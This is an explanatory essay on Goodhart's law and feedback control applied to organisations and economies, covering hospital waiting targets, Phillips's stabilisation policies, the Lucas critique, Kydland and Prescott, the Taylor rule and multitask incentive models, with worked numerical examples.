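# Goodhart's law and the control of human organisations by targets

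## Feedback control and what changes when people are being controlled

Feedback control steers a system by measuring its output, comparing the measurement with a target and acting on the difference. It keeps houses warm, ships on course and engines at a steady speed. Governments and companies use the same method on organisations of people. For example, a ministry sets hospitals a maximum waiting time, collects the figures, and rewards or penalises the managers. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a statistical regularity to break down once someone uses it for control. Economists, sociologists and managers often cite it to explain why targets go wrong in hospitals, schools and economies.

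### The thermostat

In *Cybernetics* (1948), the book that gave the study of control and communication its name, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener used the household thermostat as an example of feedback with no human in the loop. The thermostat is the controller, and the boiler, radiators and house are the controlled system. A thermometer is the sensor, the chosen room temperature is the target, and the error is the difference between the target and the measured temperature. The thermostat turns the heat up when the room is too cold and down when it is too warm. Engineers call this negative feedback because the correction opposes what the system is already doing.

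Whether the arrangement works depends on its gain and its delay. Gain is the size of the correction for each degree of error, and delay is the time before a correction shows in the readings. In a house 3 degrees too cold, a thermostat with a gain of 1.5 would first raise the temperature by 4.5 degrees. If the full effect of each correction arrives before the next reading, the house becomes 1.5 degrees too warm, then 0.75 too cold, and soon settles. If the gain is the same but every correction arrives one reading late, the swings grow, and the readings are 3 too cold, 3 too cold again, 1.5 too warm, 6 too warm, 3.75 too warm, 5.25 too cold and nearly 11 too cold. In this example the gain must stay below 2 if corrections are prompt, and below 1 if they come a reading late. Wiener derived a similar limit for a system that only passes on its input after a fixed delay, where feedback with a multiplier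 above 1 produces oscillations that grow indefinitely.

An engineer who takes this care over gain and delay can control a system without knowing it well. If a machine multiplies its input by *A*, and the feedback loop subtracts *λ* times the output from the input, the output is *A*/(1 + *λA*) times the original input. With *λ* at 1, this multiplier is 0.91 when *A* is 10 and 0.95 when *A* is 20, so doubling the machine's strength changes the output by less than 5 per cent. Similarly, a thermostat holds a room near its target on a mild day or a freezing one, and nobody has to calculate the heat loss first. This makes feedback attractive to anyone who has to run something too complicated to model, such as a hospital.

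### A hospital in the same diagram

Suppose a health ministry wants emergency patients to get prompt care and sets its hospitals a four-hour target. Each part of the thermostat has a counterpart in this system.

| Part | Heating | Waiting-time target |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Thermostat | Health ministry |
| Controlled system | Boiler, radiators, house | Managers, staff and patients |
| Sensor | Thermometer | The hospital's own record of arrivals and departures |
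| Target | 20 degrees | 95 per cent of patients through within four hours |
| Error | Degrees above or below 20 | Percentage points short of 95 |
| Gain | Heat added per degree of error | Money, inspections or jobs at stake per point missed |
| Delay | Minutes | Months, from the wait to the published figure to the ministry's response |

The ministry's goal is the wellbeing of the patients, but the table has no row for it. Wellbeing can't be measured directly, so the ministry uses a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for the goal. Here the proxy is recorded waiting time, and the target is the value it has to reach. *Notes on Targeting* (2023), an essay on the use of such intermediate targets, explains that this proxy is chosen because the longer the waits, the more likely it is that patients' wellbeing suffers. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*,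 put the relation formally. A controller cares about a goal *G*(*s*), which depends on the state *s* of the system, but knows too little to act on it. The controller therefore acts on a metric *M*(*s*) and accepts any state in which *M*(*s*) reaches some cut-off *c*. This serves the goal only to the extent that the accepted states also score well on *G*.

A heating system also has a gap between what is measured and what is wanted. The householder wants comfort, which depends on draughts and damp as well as temperature, and the thermometer hangs on one wall. If it is above a radiator, the rest of the house will be cold. The boiler cannot move the thermometer, but hospital staff can do something very similar. *Notes on Targeting* describes patients kept in ambulances, outside the point where waiting time starts to count under the target's definition. They wait just as long, but the wait is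 not recorded. Only people who know the target and its exact wording can do this.

It also matters who supplies the reading. Wiener describes a railway signalman who cannot safely assume that the signals and switches have moved with the levers, since snow may have bent a signal arm or frost jammed a switch. Each signal and switch therefore has a "telltale", a device that reports its actual state to the signal tower. He compares this with the naval custom of repeating an order back to the officer who gave it, though the sailor's reply shows only that he has heard and understood the order, not that he has carried it out. A hospital's return to its ministry is supposed to work like the telltale, but the people who compile it are reporting on their own performance.

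Staff also have aims of their own, which can distort the work even when the records are accurate. *Notes on Targeting* observes that when the target is a number of operations, surgeons tend to do many simple ones instead of a single long, complex one. Staff's own aims can also protect patients. A doctor who cares more about the patient than about the four-hour target will sometimes be right to miss it on purpose.

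Finally, people anticipate corrections. In another of Wiener's examples, a driver on an icy road gives the wheel small, quick turns to find out how slippery the surface is, and then steers accordingly. The test turns don't change how slippery the road is. A ministry that tries a mild penalty on its hospitals learns something about them, but it also warns the managers of what is coming, and they can prepare. A manager who expects this year's result to become next year's target has a reason to hold some performance back.

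### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Goodhart made his remark in *Problems of monetary management* (1975), a paper on British experience in steering the economy by the quantity of money, presented that year at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney. He said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." In a later account of its origin, reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls the sentence a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He adds that authorities that have set a target often want to show that they have met it, so they may let manipulation pass when they notice it. The thermostat diagram leaves out the possibility that the controller can have an interest in a false reading.

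Goodhart's claim is about a relation between two quantities. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, distinguishes it from the warning about spurious correlations. The relation may be genuine, but it depends on the institutions in force when statisticians collected the data, and a new policy can change those institutions.

In the mid-1970s Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on the evaluation of social programmes, made a broader and more pessimistic claim. In the version that Manheim and Garrabrant quote, he said that "the more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making", the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt" the activities it was supposed to track. His example of a police force judged by the share of crimes it solved shows both effects. Officers could make the figure misleading by failing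 to record complaints. They could also distort justice by rewarding a burglar with a lighter sentence for confessing to a string of unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed. Campbell admitted that most of his evidence was anecdotal.

The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the British anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who drew on the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It appears in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on the audit of British universities. *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)* quotes her example of examination marks, in which the more a certain performance is expected, the less well it distinguishes one candidate from another. She traces the habit of setting targets for attainment to a 1792 proposal to mark all examination answers with numbers, which made attainment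 measurable.

People often confuse Goodhart's, Campbell's and Strathern's claims. Even *Goodhart's and Campbell's Law are different*, a short note written to distinguish two of them, attributes Strathern's sentence to Goodhart. The differences matter because each claim needs its own evidence. Suppose that, before the four-hour target, hospitals with short waits also had lower death rates. Goodhart's claim is that this association will weaken under the target. That could happen with every record accurate and no patient worse off, for instance if hospitals cut waits by hiring clerks to speed up discharge. Campbell's claim requires false records or worse care. Strathern's could come true because the target succeeded. If every hospital really gets 95 per cent of its patients through in four hours, patients are better off, but the figure no longer separates good hospitals from bad ones. A study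 can therefore find that a measure no longer separates good performers from bad ones without showing that anyone was harmed.

### Wiener's doubts

More than twenty-five years before Goodhart's remark, the anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead urged Wiener to devote much of his energy to social and economic problems. He agreed that society has its own dynamics, in which feedback plays an important part, but he did not agree that his methods would do society much good. He described the hopes that some of his friends had for those methods as "false".

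One reason was the data. Wiener argued that social statistics come in very short runs, whereas a good statistic needs "long runs under essentially constant conditions". He saw little use in pooling figures for the steel industry from before and after the Bessemer process, the first cheap way of making steel in bulk, because the longer series would only appear to contain more information. This objection is more serious for forecasting than for feedback, whose merit is that it can work even when the controlled system is poorly understood. But a controller still has to know roughly how strong a correction is safe and how long it takes to act, and a government that receives a few readings a year from a changing economy may never find out.

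Wiener's other main reason was that observers of society disturb what they observe. Astronomers are too small to influence the stars, and physicists are too large to care about anything but the average behaviour of molecules, but social scientists study people on their own scale. He wrote that "an investigation of the stock market is likely to upset the stock market", and he doubted that any community his anthropologist friends had visited would ever be quite the same again. In these examples inquiry alone causes the disturbance, without any reward or penalty. A target adds both, so the disturbance that worried Goodhart and Campbell ought to be larger than the one that worried Wiener. He also drew a milder conclusion than they did, that results in the social sciences could never be good "to more than a very few decimal places".

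Wiener came closer to the problem of gaming when he discussed the market. He disagreed with the many contemporaries who held that free competition regulates itself, much as the body keeps its temperature steady. He treated the market as a game in the mathematical sense, in which each player chooses moves with the other players' moves in mind. When there are many players, alliances form and dissolve without ever settling. He thought small, closely knit communities were an exception and regulated themselves rather well, because neighbours see one another's conduct and nobody can escape their opinion. In large societies, wealth, privacy and control of the press let powerful people escape it. To those who hoped that someone would install better regulation from above, he replied with the fable of the mice who resolve to bell the cat, asking who would do it and what would stop the ruthless from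 taking the controls back.

The engineer turned economist A. W. Phillips nevertheless applied control theory to a national economy in the 1950s, and the British management theorist Stafford Beer tried in the early 1970s to run Chile's economy from a central computing hub. According to *Control*, an essay on cybernetics and society, the Polish economist Oskar Lange held that regulating technical equipment and regulating economies follow the same principles. Campbell had himself been hopeful. His *Reforms as Experiments* (1969) urged the United States to try out social programmes, find out whether they worked, and then keep, modify or discard them, which is a feedback loop with legislation as the correction. Even Wiener, according to *Control*, wrote in 1964 that the science of control did apply to sociology and economics.

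### Kind or degree

*Control* argues that controlling people differs in kind, not just in degree, from controlling a machine. A society has no single objective, its members have wills of their own, and the people being controlled have a claim to steer their controllers in return. But the essay concedes that a single organisation is more like a machine than a whole society is, because it is supposed to have a well-specified objective. Hospitals and schools therefore fall somewhere between machines and societies.

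Manheim and Garrabrant's work can be used to support the opposite view, because several of the failures they describe can occur when no people are being controlled. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. A developer who builds many windmills at a windy site can slow the wind enough that the measurements used to choose the site are no longer accurate. Only one of their four main categories, "adversarial", depends on someone else with different aims.

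If controlling people differs from controlling a boiler only in degree, then sensors that the controlled people cannot tamper with, shorter delays and gentler corrections should work on organisations too. If it differs in kind, people will adapt to each remedy in turn, and a better measure of one part of their work will shift their neglect to another part that nobody measures.

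## Control theory applied to a national economy

Delays and random errors can lead a government to destabilise an economy even if nobody anticipates its policy, falsifies figures or neglects unmeasured work. The engineers and economists who applied feedback control to national economies after the Second World War knew both dangers and designed policies to cope with them. In the 1970s a group of economists based in America raised a further objection, that people foresee policy and act accordingly. Some of them concluded that control theory had no place in economic planning.

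### Delay and random error

Let *x*(*t*) be the shortfall of national output from its target in period *t*, and suppose the government's correction is *k* times the shortfall it sees. With up-to-date figures,

*x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) − *k x*(*t*).

If *k* is 1.2, every correction is a fifth too large, but the shortfall soon vanishes, as the error did for the thermostat with prompt corrections. Now suppose that statisticians need one period to compile the figures, so that the government corrects last period's reading:

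*x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) − *k x*(*t* − 1).

With the same *k*, a new shortfall of £10 billion produces gaps of 10, 10, −2, −14, −11.6, 5.2, 19.1, 12.9, −10.1 and −25.5 billion pounds in successive periods. A path on which the gap is multiplied by *r* each period must satisfy *r*² − *r* + *k* = 0. When *k* exceeds 1/4, the two roots are complex numbers of size √*k*, so the gap oscillates and its swings change by a factor of √*k* per period. The swings die away if *k* is below 1 and grow if it is above 1, which explains the thermostat's limit for late corrections. If the figures are two periods late, the limit drops to about 0.62.

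In a national economy, there are long delays in both measuring conditions and adjusting policy. *Everything Is Under Control* (American Scientist, 2009) compares the problem to a shower in which hot water takes several seconds to arrive, so the bather keeps turning the tap and is alternately scalded and frozen. Statistics on jobs, sales and earnings come out weekly, monthly or quarterly, central banks revise interest rates every month or two, and governments change most taxes and spending once a year. The full effects of these policy changes take months more to appear.

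Economists disagree about how much damage overcorrection has done. Athanasios Orphanides of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, argued that overaggressive corrections in the 1970s contributed to that decade's high inflation and stagnation. Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the Federal Reserve, partly blamed timid policy for the depth of the 1930s depression. Christopher Sims simulated the 1930s economy under the modern Federal Reserve's policies and the modern economy under those of the 1930s, and found that the swap made little difference to either.

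Correcting random errors can make them worse, even when the controller's information arrives without delay. The American statistician W. Edwards Deming demonstrated this with a funnel. An operator drops marbles through it at a mark on the table, and although the aim is right, they scatter around the mark with variance σ². Suppose the operator then moves the funnel after each drop, by the full distance of the miss and in the opposite direction. Each marble now misses the mark by its own random error minus the previous marble's. The two errors are independent, so their variances add, and the scatter has a variance of 2σ². An operator who corrects only a fraction *k* of each miss gets 2/(2 − *k*) times the original variance, which is 11 per cent more at *k* = 0.2. When the misses are due only to chance, it is best not to move the funnel. Moving it helps only if the aim itself has shifted, for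 instance because somebody has knocked the table.

Milton Friedman, who opposed active economic stabilisation, published a related result in 1953. Chatelain and Ralf (2020) restate it in *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy*, a history of control theory in economics. If policy adds its own movements to those of the economy, the variance of the total is σₑ² + σₚ² + 2ρσₑσₚ, where σₑ is the standard deviation of the economy's movements, σₚ is that of the policy's, and ρ is the correlation between the two. Policy reduces the variance only if ρ is below −σₚ/(2σₑ). A policy whose movements are as large as the economy's therefore needs a correlation below −0.5, and it doubles the variance if the correlation is zero, as Deming's operator does. Chatelain and Ralf point out that Friedman's formula contains no delays. A policy could therefore meet his condition and still cause growing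 oscillations.

### Phillips's machine and his three policies

In 1949 A. W. Phillips, a New Zealand electrical engineer, showed staff and students at the London School of Economics a seven-foot machine of tanks, pipes and valves that he had developed with the economist Walter Newlyn. Coloured water running through it represented the national income. The water divided into streams for taxes, savings, consumption and imports, and flowed back as spending. Cranks and shaped cams set the flows, so an operator could change taxes or interest rates and watch the levels adjust. Mathematically, the machine solved a set of differential equations.

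Phillips meant his hydraulic model of the economy for teaching people who could not follow the mathematics. *If Bill Phillips were Governor ...?* (Scobie, 2020), a review of his influence on economic policy, cites the economist David Colander's view that the model was unsuited to recommending policies because it had no "purposeful forward-looking agents". It could not, for example, represent people saving more now because they expect a tax rise.

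In *Stabilisation Policy in a Closed Economy* (1954), drawn from his doctoral thesis, Phillips set out three ways for a government to correct a fall in demand. Suppose people spend 75p of each pound of income. One person's spending is another's income, so a £1 billion fall in demand eventually leaves output £4 billion below target if the government does nothing.

- A proportional policy sets extra government spending in proportion to the current shortfall. If the government spends 50p for each pound of shortfall, output settles £1.33 billion below target. The gap never closes completely, because at zero shortfall the extra spending would stop and the original loss of demand would still be there.
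- An integral policy sets extra spending in proportion to the shortfall accumulated since the trouble began. Spending keeps rising until output is back on target, which removes the error that a proportional policy leaves. But if output is still rising as it reaches the target, the extra spending by then exceeds the lost demand and carries output past it. In Phillips's model an integral policy on its own tended to produce cycles.
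- A derivative policy responds to the speed at which output is changing. It resists falls and rises alike, which damps the cycles. It does nothing about a shortfall that has stopped changing, so on its own it would leave the full £4 billion.

Phillips therefore combined them, as the designer of a car's cruise control does. He warned that a policy might look satisfactory in its final equilibrium yet "even cause a previously stable system to become unstable" on the way there. When he let prices vary in the model, he found that people who expected a price rise to continue could amplify a disturbance, while people who expected it to reverse helped the proportional policy to work.

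Engineers soon developed a more ambitious method, optimal control, and economists took it up in the 1960s. The planner defines a loss, typically the squared distance of each variable from its target plus a penalty for moving the policy instrument, added up over time. A computer searches for the policy with the smallest loss. In May 1972 about 40 economists and 20 control engineers met at Princeton to discuss applications. The Federal Reserve had a model with hundreds of equations, and its staff collected the model's simulations in a book of policy options. Some economists wanted to replace the book with a single recommended policy calculated by optimal control.

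### Lucas on anticipation

The equations in such a model describe how households and firms behaved in the past. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the American economist Robert Lucas argued that they could not show what would happen under a new policy. He reasoned that the equations consist of people's best decision rules, which change when the patterns in what people have to forecast, such as prices, incomes and taxes, change. A new policy changes those patterns, so it also changes the equations. This argument is now known as the Lucas critique.

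One of Lucas's examples was the Phillips curve. In 1958 Phillips published British data from 1861 to 1957 in which wages rose faster when unemployment was low. During the 1960s many economists, especially in the United States, took this relation to mean that a government could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. Lucas imagined sellers in many separate markets who see the price of their own goods but not the general price level. When the price of their goods rises, they can't tell whether demand for those goods has grown or all prices have gone up. They assume some of each and produce more. Output therefore rises above its trend only when prices are higher than people expected.

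Suppose each percentage point of unexpected inflation raises output by half a per cent, and inflation has varied around an average of 2 per cent. In the records, output is half a per cent above trend in years with 3 per cent inflation and half a per cent below in years with 1 per cent. A government that trusted this pattern and moved inflation permanently to 5 per cent would expect 1.5 per cent more output, but the gain would disappear once people expected 5 per cent inflation. The slope of the relation can change as well as its position. If the new policy makes the general price level more erratic, sellers learn to read less into a higher price and respond to it less.

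This example shows a mechanism for Goodhart's law that does not require anyone to misreport a price or game a target. The statistical relation was real, but using it for control changed the expectations that had produced it.

Anticipation can strengthen a policy as well as weaken it, so the usual models could badly underestimate or overestimate a policy's effect. Lucas examined tax credits for investment, which governments had used to stimulate spending in recessions. The standard estimates assumed that firms would regard any credit as permanent, but a firm that expects a credit to end soon has a reason to bring its purchases forward. Using plausible values for interest and depreciation, he calculated that switching on a frequent but always short-lived credit would raise the capital firms wanted by about seven times as much as the standard method implied. For a credit that was typically off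 for five years and on for one, the increase was about four and a half times as much.

Lucas accepted that the models were good at short-term forecasting, and he did not assume that people would understand every policy immediately. He argued that people will work out the new pattern slowly and unpredictably if a government changes course without explanation, but that economists have some hope of predicting the response if it adopts a clear rule and explains it. He wrote that policymakers who want to forecast what citizens will do "must take the latter into their confidence".

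Evidence cited in American Scientist suggests that people's anticipation of policy has a smaller effect than Lucas feared. Ray Fair of Yale tested versions of a model of the American economy in which people based their decisions on predictions of future policy, and the results suggested that such behaviour was uncommon. Glenn Rudebusch of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco reached a similar conclusion in another series of studies. These findings are about a whole economy, in which most households have little to gain from studying the central bank, whereas a hospital manager whose job depends on one published figure has a much stronger reason to look ahead.

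Phillips may have seen the problem before Lucas published it. Scobie finds "a suggestion" of the Lucas critique in an unpublished note that Phillips wrote in 1972, after he had moved to the University of Auckland. *The last paper* (2010), the chapter on the note in his collected works, is subtitled "a foreshadowing of the Lucas Critique?", and the question mark seems right. A 1956 paper offers firmer evidence. In it, Phillips discussed what a government should do about excess demand for foreign currency, and argued that the effect of any measure would depend on how households and firms responded. To compare policies, a government would have to know how those responses would change from one policy to another. This is close to Lucas's central argument, though Phillips did not turn it into a general case against the models then in use.

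### A correct objective and a worse result

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, went further than Lucas. They assumed that the government had an agreed social objective and full knowledge of the timing and size of its policies' effects. They argued that it would still do badly if it chose the best available action at each moment, because planning is "a game against rational economic agents" rather than against nature. They concluded that control theory could not be applied to economic planning when expectations are rational, meaning that people's forecasts are right on average given what they know.

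Their simplest example is a flood plain. Suppose it is best for everyone if nobody builds there, but once houses exist, it is worth paying for dams and levees to protect them. A government that always does what is best in the circumstances will protect any houses it finds. People know this, so they build, and the government then pays for the dams. If it could convince people beforehand that it would never build dams, they would stay away.

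The fault arises because people make their first decisions partly on the basis of what they expect the government to do later. By the time the government acts, those decisions have been made, so a government choosing afresh has no reason to consider how expectations of its policy affected them. Kydland and Prescott call its choices "consistent" because at each date they are the best available given what has already happened. They show that consistent choices are also the best overall plan only if later policy has no effect on earlier decisions, or if that effect makes no difference to welfare. Patents pose the same problem. Once an invention exists, society would gain by letting everyone copy it, but few people recommend cancelling patents, because inventors would anticipate this and have less reason to invent.

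In their main example the government dislikes both inflation and unemployment. With convenient numbers, let unemployment be

*u* = 5 − (*x* − *x*ᵉ),

where *x* is inflation and *x*ᵉ is the inflation people expect, all in per cent. Unemployment is 5 per cent unless inflation takes people by surprise. Let the loss to society be *u*² + *x*². People form their expectations first, and then the government chooses *x*. Taking *x*ᵉ as given, it minimises (5 + *x*ᵉ − *x*)² + *x*², and the answer is *x* = (5 + *x*ᵉ)/2. If people expect no inflation, the best choice is therefore 2.5 per cent. But people who understand the government's position will not expect zero. Their forecast is right only when *x* = *x*ᵉ, and that happens at 5 per cent.

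| Expected inflation | Government's choice | Unemployment | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, bound by a promise | 5 | 25 |
| 0 | 2.5, breaking the promise | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 5, free to choose | 5 | 50 |
| 5 | 0, without warning | 10 | 100 |

If the government is free to choose the inflation rate, the country's loss is 50. A binding promise of zero inflation would halve it. Unemployment is the same in both cases, so the extra inflation brings no benefit. Good intentions are not enough to avoid the loss, because if people expect 5 per cent inflation and the government suddenly delivers zero, unemployment doubles and the loss rises to 100 (last row).

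The government in this case minimises society's true loss rather than a proxy for it, measures everything correctly and faces no false reports, so a better measure would not help. It would do better without the freedom to choose, and the remedy is therefore a commitment that people believe. For a waiting-time target that leaves out part of what patients need, the remedy is a more complete measure.

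Kydland and Prescott also simulated what happens when the government doesn't understand that behaviour depends on policy. In their model a government used a tax credit to steady investment. Economists estimated how firms invested, the government calculated the best policy assuming firms would keep investing the same way, firms adapted, and the economists estimated again. (Machine-learning researchers now study similar loops as "performative prediction".) The process usually settled down. In one case performance improved in the first two rounds but deteriorated after the third, and the final policy was clearly worse than leaving the credit alone, with variables roughly 10 per cent further from their targets on average. In another case it never settled, and the economy swung more widely with each revision.

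These results give less reason to reject feedback than the paper's conclusion suggests. In the cases where the process settled, Kydland and Prescott searched for a better policy and found one, which was another linear feedback rule. The simulations are therefore evidence against choosing a correction on the assumption that behaviour will stay fixed, but a government might still be able to announce a good feedback rule and keep to it. Kydland and Prescott nevertheless advised governments not to attempt active stabilisation until economists had a tested theory of fluctuations. In the meantime they preferred constant tax rates and constant growth in the money supply. The money-growth rule was a stricter form of the monetary targets that several governments were then adopting.

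### Were the critiques overstated?

Chatelain and Ralf argue that Lucas, Kydland and Prescott stretched sound points into false conclusions, and that the result was a long delay in the use of newer control methods in economics. They reduce the dispute to one equation,

*π*(*t* + 1) = *A π*(*t*) + *B i*(*t*) + a random shock,

where *π* is inflation's distance from target, *i* is the interest rate's distance from its normal level and *A* is the share of a disturbance that would carry over into the next period if the central bank did nothing. If the bank follows the rule *i* = *F π*, the share becomes *A* + *BF*. Higher interest rates lower inflation, so *B* is negative, and a positive *F* makes disturbances fade faster.

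When *A* is zero, no part of a disturbance carries over, so the bank is in the same position as Deming's operator and should leave the interest rate alone. Friedman's preference for fixed policies is right for such an economy. But Chatelain and Ralf point out that economists never observe macroeconomic series without persistence. When part of each disturbance carries over, a bank that cares about inflation can usually do better by responding, provided it knows *A* and *B* well enough.

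On their account, the Lucas critique is essentially a problem of finding *A* and *B*. The records show only the combined figure *A* + *BF*, which changes when the bank changes its rule. Suppose that 90 per cent of a disturbance would carry over without intervention (*A*), and that policy reduces this to 40 per cent (*A* + *BF*). An economist who mistakes the 40 per cent for the economy's behaviour without intervention will recommend the wrong correction. The same confusion can arise with a boiler. If its thermostat works perfectly, the boiler burns more fuel on cold days and the indoor temperature never changes, so the records show no relation between fuel and warmth. Successful control alone has destroyed the statistical regularity, without anyone anticipating anything.

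Economists have known since the 1950s that they can separate two-way effects of this kind by finding an outside event that moves one side of the relation and not the other. Chatelain and Ralf concede that such events are hard to find in national statistics. Separating the effects is therefore seriously difficult in practice, though not impossible. For years a standard statistical method appeared to show that inflation rose after central banks raised interest rates, probably because banks raise rates when inflation is already rising. A bank that believed this result would cut rates when it should raise them.

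Their history is partisan, and in one place it is unfair to Lucas. They quote his remark that a possibility "cannot in principle be substantiated empirically" as if he meant the possibility that feedback rules work. In the original, he means the possibility that an official or committee with a free hand might do better than any rule. His own definition of a rule allows policy to respond to the state of the economy, and he considered the effects of such rules predictable when people understood them. He objected to unannounced and arbitrary policy changes, and a published feedback rule is neither unannounced nor arbitrary.

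Chatelain and Ralf make a stronger case against Kydland and Prescott. In 1973 two control engineers, Marwan Simaan and Jose Cruz, had already analysed games in which a leader announces a plan and a follower responds. They found that if the leader recalculates later, the plan that was best at the outset no longer is. This is the general form of the flood-plain problem. When Kydland presented the economic version at a conference in 1975, a control engineer in the audience reportedly said that there was "no problem", because one only had to treat it as a game. Control theory could therefore handle anticipation, as long as the leader could be held to the plan. Kydland and Prescott published work along these lines in 1980.

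The inflation example also assumes, debatably, that the government wants zero unemployment, although unemployment returns to 5 per cent whatever the government does. If the government were content with 5 per cent, its loss would be (*u* − 5)² + *x*², and its best response to expected inflation would be *x* = *x*ᵉ/2. The only correct forecast would then be zero, and the problem would disappear. Chatelain and Ralf regard the lower unemployment target as a distortion that the model's users wrote into the central bank's preferences. Defenders of the assumption reply that taxes and unemployment benefits keep unemployment above its efficient level, so a government acting in society's interests would want to reduce it. The choice of assumption matters a great deal for whether central banks really have a bias towards inflation, but less for the general argument, because the flood-plain case needs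 no such distortion.

The inflation example has little historical support. The economist Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, observed that the inflation of the 1970s had more obvious causes, including the Vietnam War and two oil shocks. He added that central banks brought inflation down, painfully, within a few years of Kydland and Prescott's paper, even though the theory implied that they should have been tempted to let it continue.

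Blinder also argued that active policy had already worked, because output fluctuated much less in the 1950s and 1960s than before the war. Lucas himself reported in 1987 that consumption had varied about three times as much around its trend before the war as after it. But governments had also regulated banks more tightly and controlled international flows of capital, and those decades had no banking crises. Comparing the two periods can't separate these causes.

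### The Taylor rule

Feedback returned to academic economics under a new name. In 1993 the American economist John Taylor, whose undergraduate thesis had built on Phillips's stabilisation policies, proposed a formula for the federal funds rate, the rate at which American banks lend to one another overnight and which the Federal Reserve steers:

*i* = *π* + ½(*π* − 2) + ½*y* + 2 = 1.5*π* + 0.5*y* + 1.

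Here *π* is the inflation rate and *y* is the percentage by which output exceeds its sustainable level. When inflation is at its 2 per cent target and output is at its sustainable level, the formula gives an interest rate of 4 per cent. If inflation rises to 4 per cent and output is 1 per cent too high, it gives 7.5 per cent. The formula is Phillips's proportional policy, with interest rates in place of government spending.

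The most important number is the coefficient on inflation, 1.5, because it has to be greater than 1. Borrowers care about the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus inflation. Suppose that each extra point on the real rate lowers next year's inflation by 0.4 points, and that inflation is 1 point above target. With a coefficient of 1.5, the central bank raises the real rate by half a point, and next year's inflation is 0.8 points above target. With a coefficient of 0.75, the bank appears to be fighting inflation because it raises the interest rate, but the rate rises by less than inflation, so the real rate falls by a quarter of a point and inflation climbs to 1.1 points above target.

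In the older debate, "rules" meant fixed settings, such as constant growth in the money supply, and "discretion" included any systematic response to booms and recessions. Taylor called a systematic response a rule, provided the central bank followed a stated formula. Chatelain and Ralf treat this as clever rhetoric that let Friedman's opponents win the debate using his own term. The change was also substantive, because a published formula gives the public the clear pattern that Lucas asked for, and a bank that follows it can still use feedback while accepting some of the restraint that Kydland and Prescott recommended. Publishing a formula does not force the bank to follow it, however, so the promise's credibility depends on the bank's reputation or legal mandate.

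The formula soon became a standard reference for central banks, but the evidence behind it was thin. Taylor showed that it roughly matched American interest rates over 24 quarters, from 1987 to 1992, with rounded coefficients and no statistical tests. When Chatelain and Ralf estimated the coefficients for the same period from revised data, they got 0.75 for inflation and 0.75 for output. Taken at face value, an inflation coefficient below 1 is too low to keep inflation stable. Yet inflation did not rise out of control in those years, perhaps because the Federal Reserve's strong response to output also restrained prices. Twenty-four observations, from data that officials did not have at the time, are not enough to establish which coefficients the Federal Reserve was using, and even a close match would not show that the rule had made the economy steadier.

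The financial crisis ended a long period of mild recessions and low inflation. In 2009, an article in American Scientist objected, on engineering grounds, that Taylor's formula makes no allowance for instability that the controller itself causes, or for uncertainty about the economy's present state. Its author knew of nobody who routinely calculated how close a major economy's policies brought it to instability, as designers of aircraft controls would. The Federal Reserve's own staff had kept working with feedback rules, and by 2012 optimal control was again being discussed in public. In a speech that year Janet Yellen, then the bank's vice chair, presented an interest-rate path that minimised a loss made up of squared deviations of unemployment from 5.5 per cent and inflation from 2 per cent, plus a penalty for abrupt changes in the interest rate.

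## Models of how a measure separates from its goal

A central bank can measure inflation and unemployment, which are close to what it wants to control. Most organisations can measure only part of what they want. A school can count correct answers in an examination but cannot count curiosity. Economists have modelled what employees do when their pay depends on the measurable part of their work. More recently, mathematicians have worked out when picking the highest scores stops serving the goal, even if nobody reacts to being measured.

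### An agent with several tasks

Economists' standard model of incentive pay used to assume that the worker has a single task. An employer (the "principal") pays a worker (the "agent") for measured output. Paying more per unit of output gets more effort, but it also makes the worker's pay depend more on luck, and a cautious worker wants compensation for that risk. The best rate balances the extra effort against this compensation. By this reasoning, bonuses should be common wherever output is easy to measure, yet many employers who could measure it pay a fixed wage.

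Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained this with a model in which an agent divides effort among several tasks, at a personal cost that depends on the whole combination. The principal benefits from every task but can measure only some, and pays a fixed sum plus a bonus for each unit of measured performance. The agent chooses the combination that maximises pay minus personal cost. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assumed that people will do some work without extra reward, so a fixed wage still gets something done.

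One of their examples was the American dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Suppose a teacher divides effort between examined skills and everything else, and the value of the teaching is the product of the two. On a fixed wage, the teacher puts 5 units into each, and the value is 25. With a bonus for examination results, the teacher puts 10 units into examined skills and 2 into everything else. Total effort has risen from 10 to 12, but the value has fallen to 20. A head teacher who looks only at hours and results will think the bonus a success. Neglecting unmeasured work to do well on measured work is called output distortion.

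These figures follow from a simple cost function. If *a* is examined effort and *b* is unexamined effort, let the teacher's cost be

½(*a* − 5)² + 0.6(*a* − 5)(*b* − 5) + ½(*b* − 5)².

The cost is lowest when *a* and *b* are both 5. The middle term makes each task more tiring as the teacher does more of the other, so the teacher cuts *b* by 0.6 for each extra unit of *a*.

| Bonus per unit of examined effort | Examined effort | Unexamined effort | Value | Value minus teacher's cost |
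|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.64 | 6 | 4.4 | 26.4 | 26.1 |
| 3.2 | 10 | 2 | 20 | 12 |

A small bonus does some good here, but one five times as large does a lot of harm. The best bonus is about 0.7, even though this teacher doesn't mind risk and the examination measures examined effort perfectly. The employer has to keep the bonus low because the examination doesn't measure all of the teacher's work.

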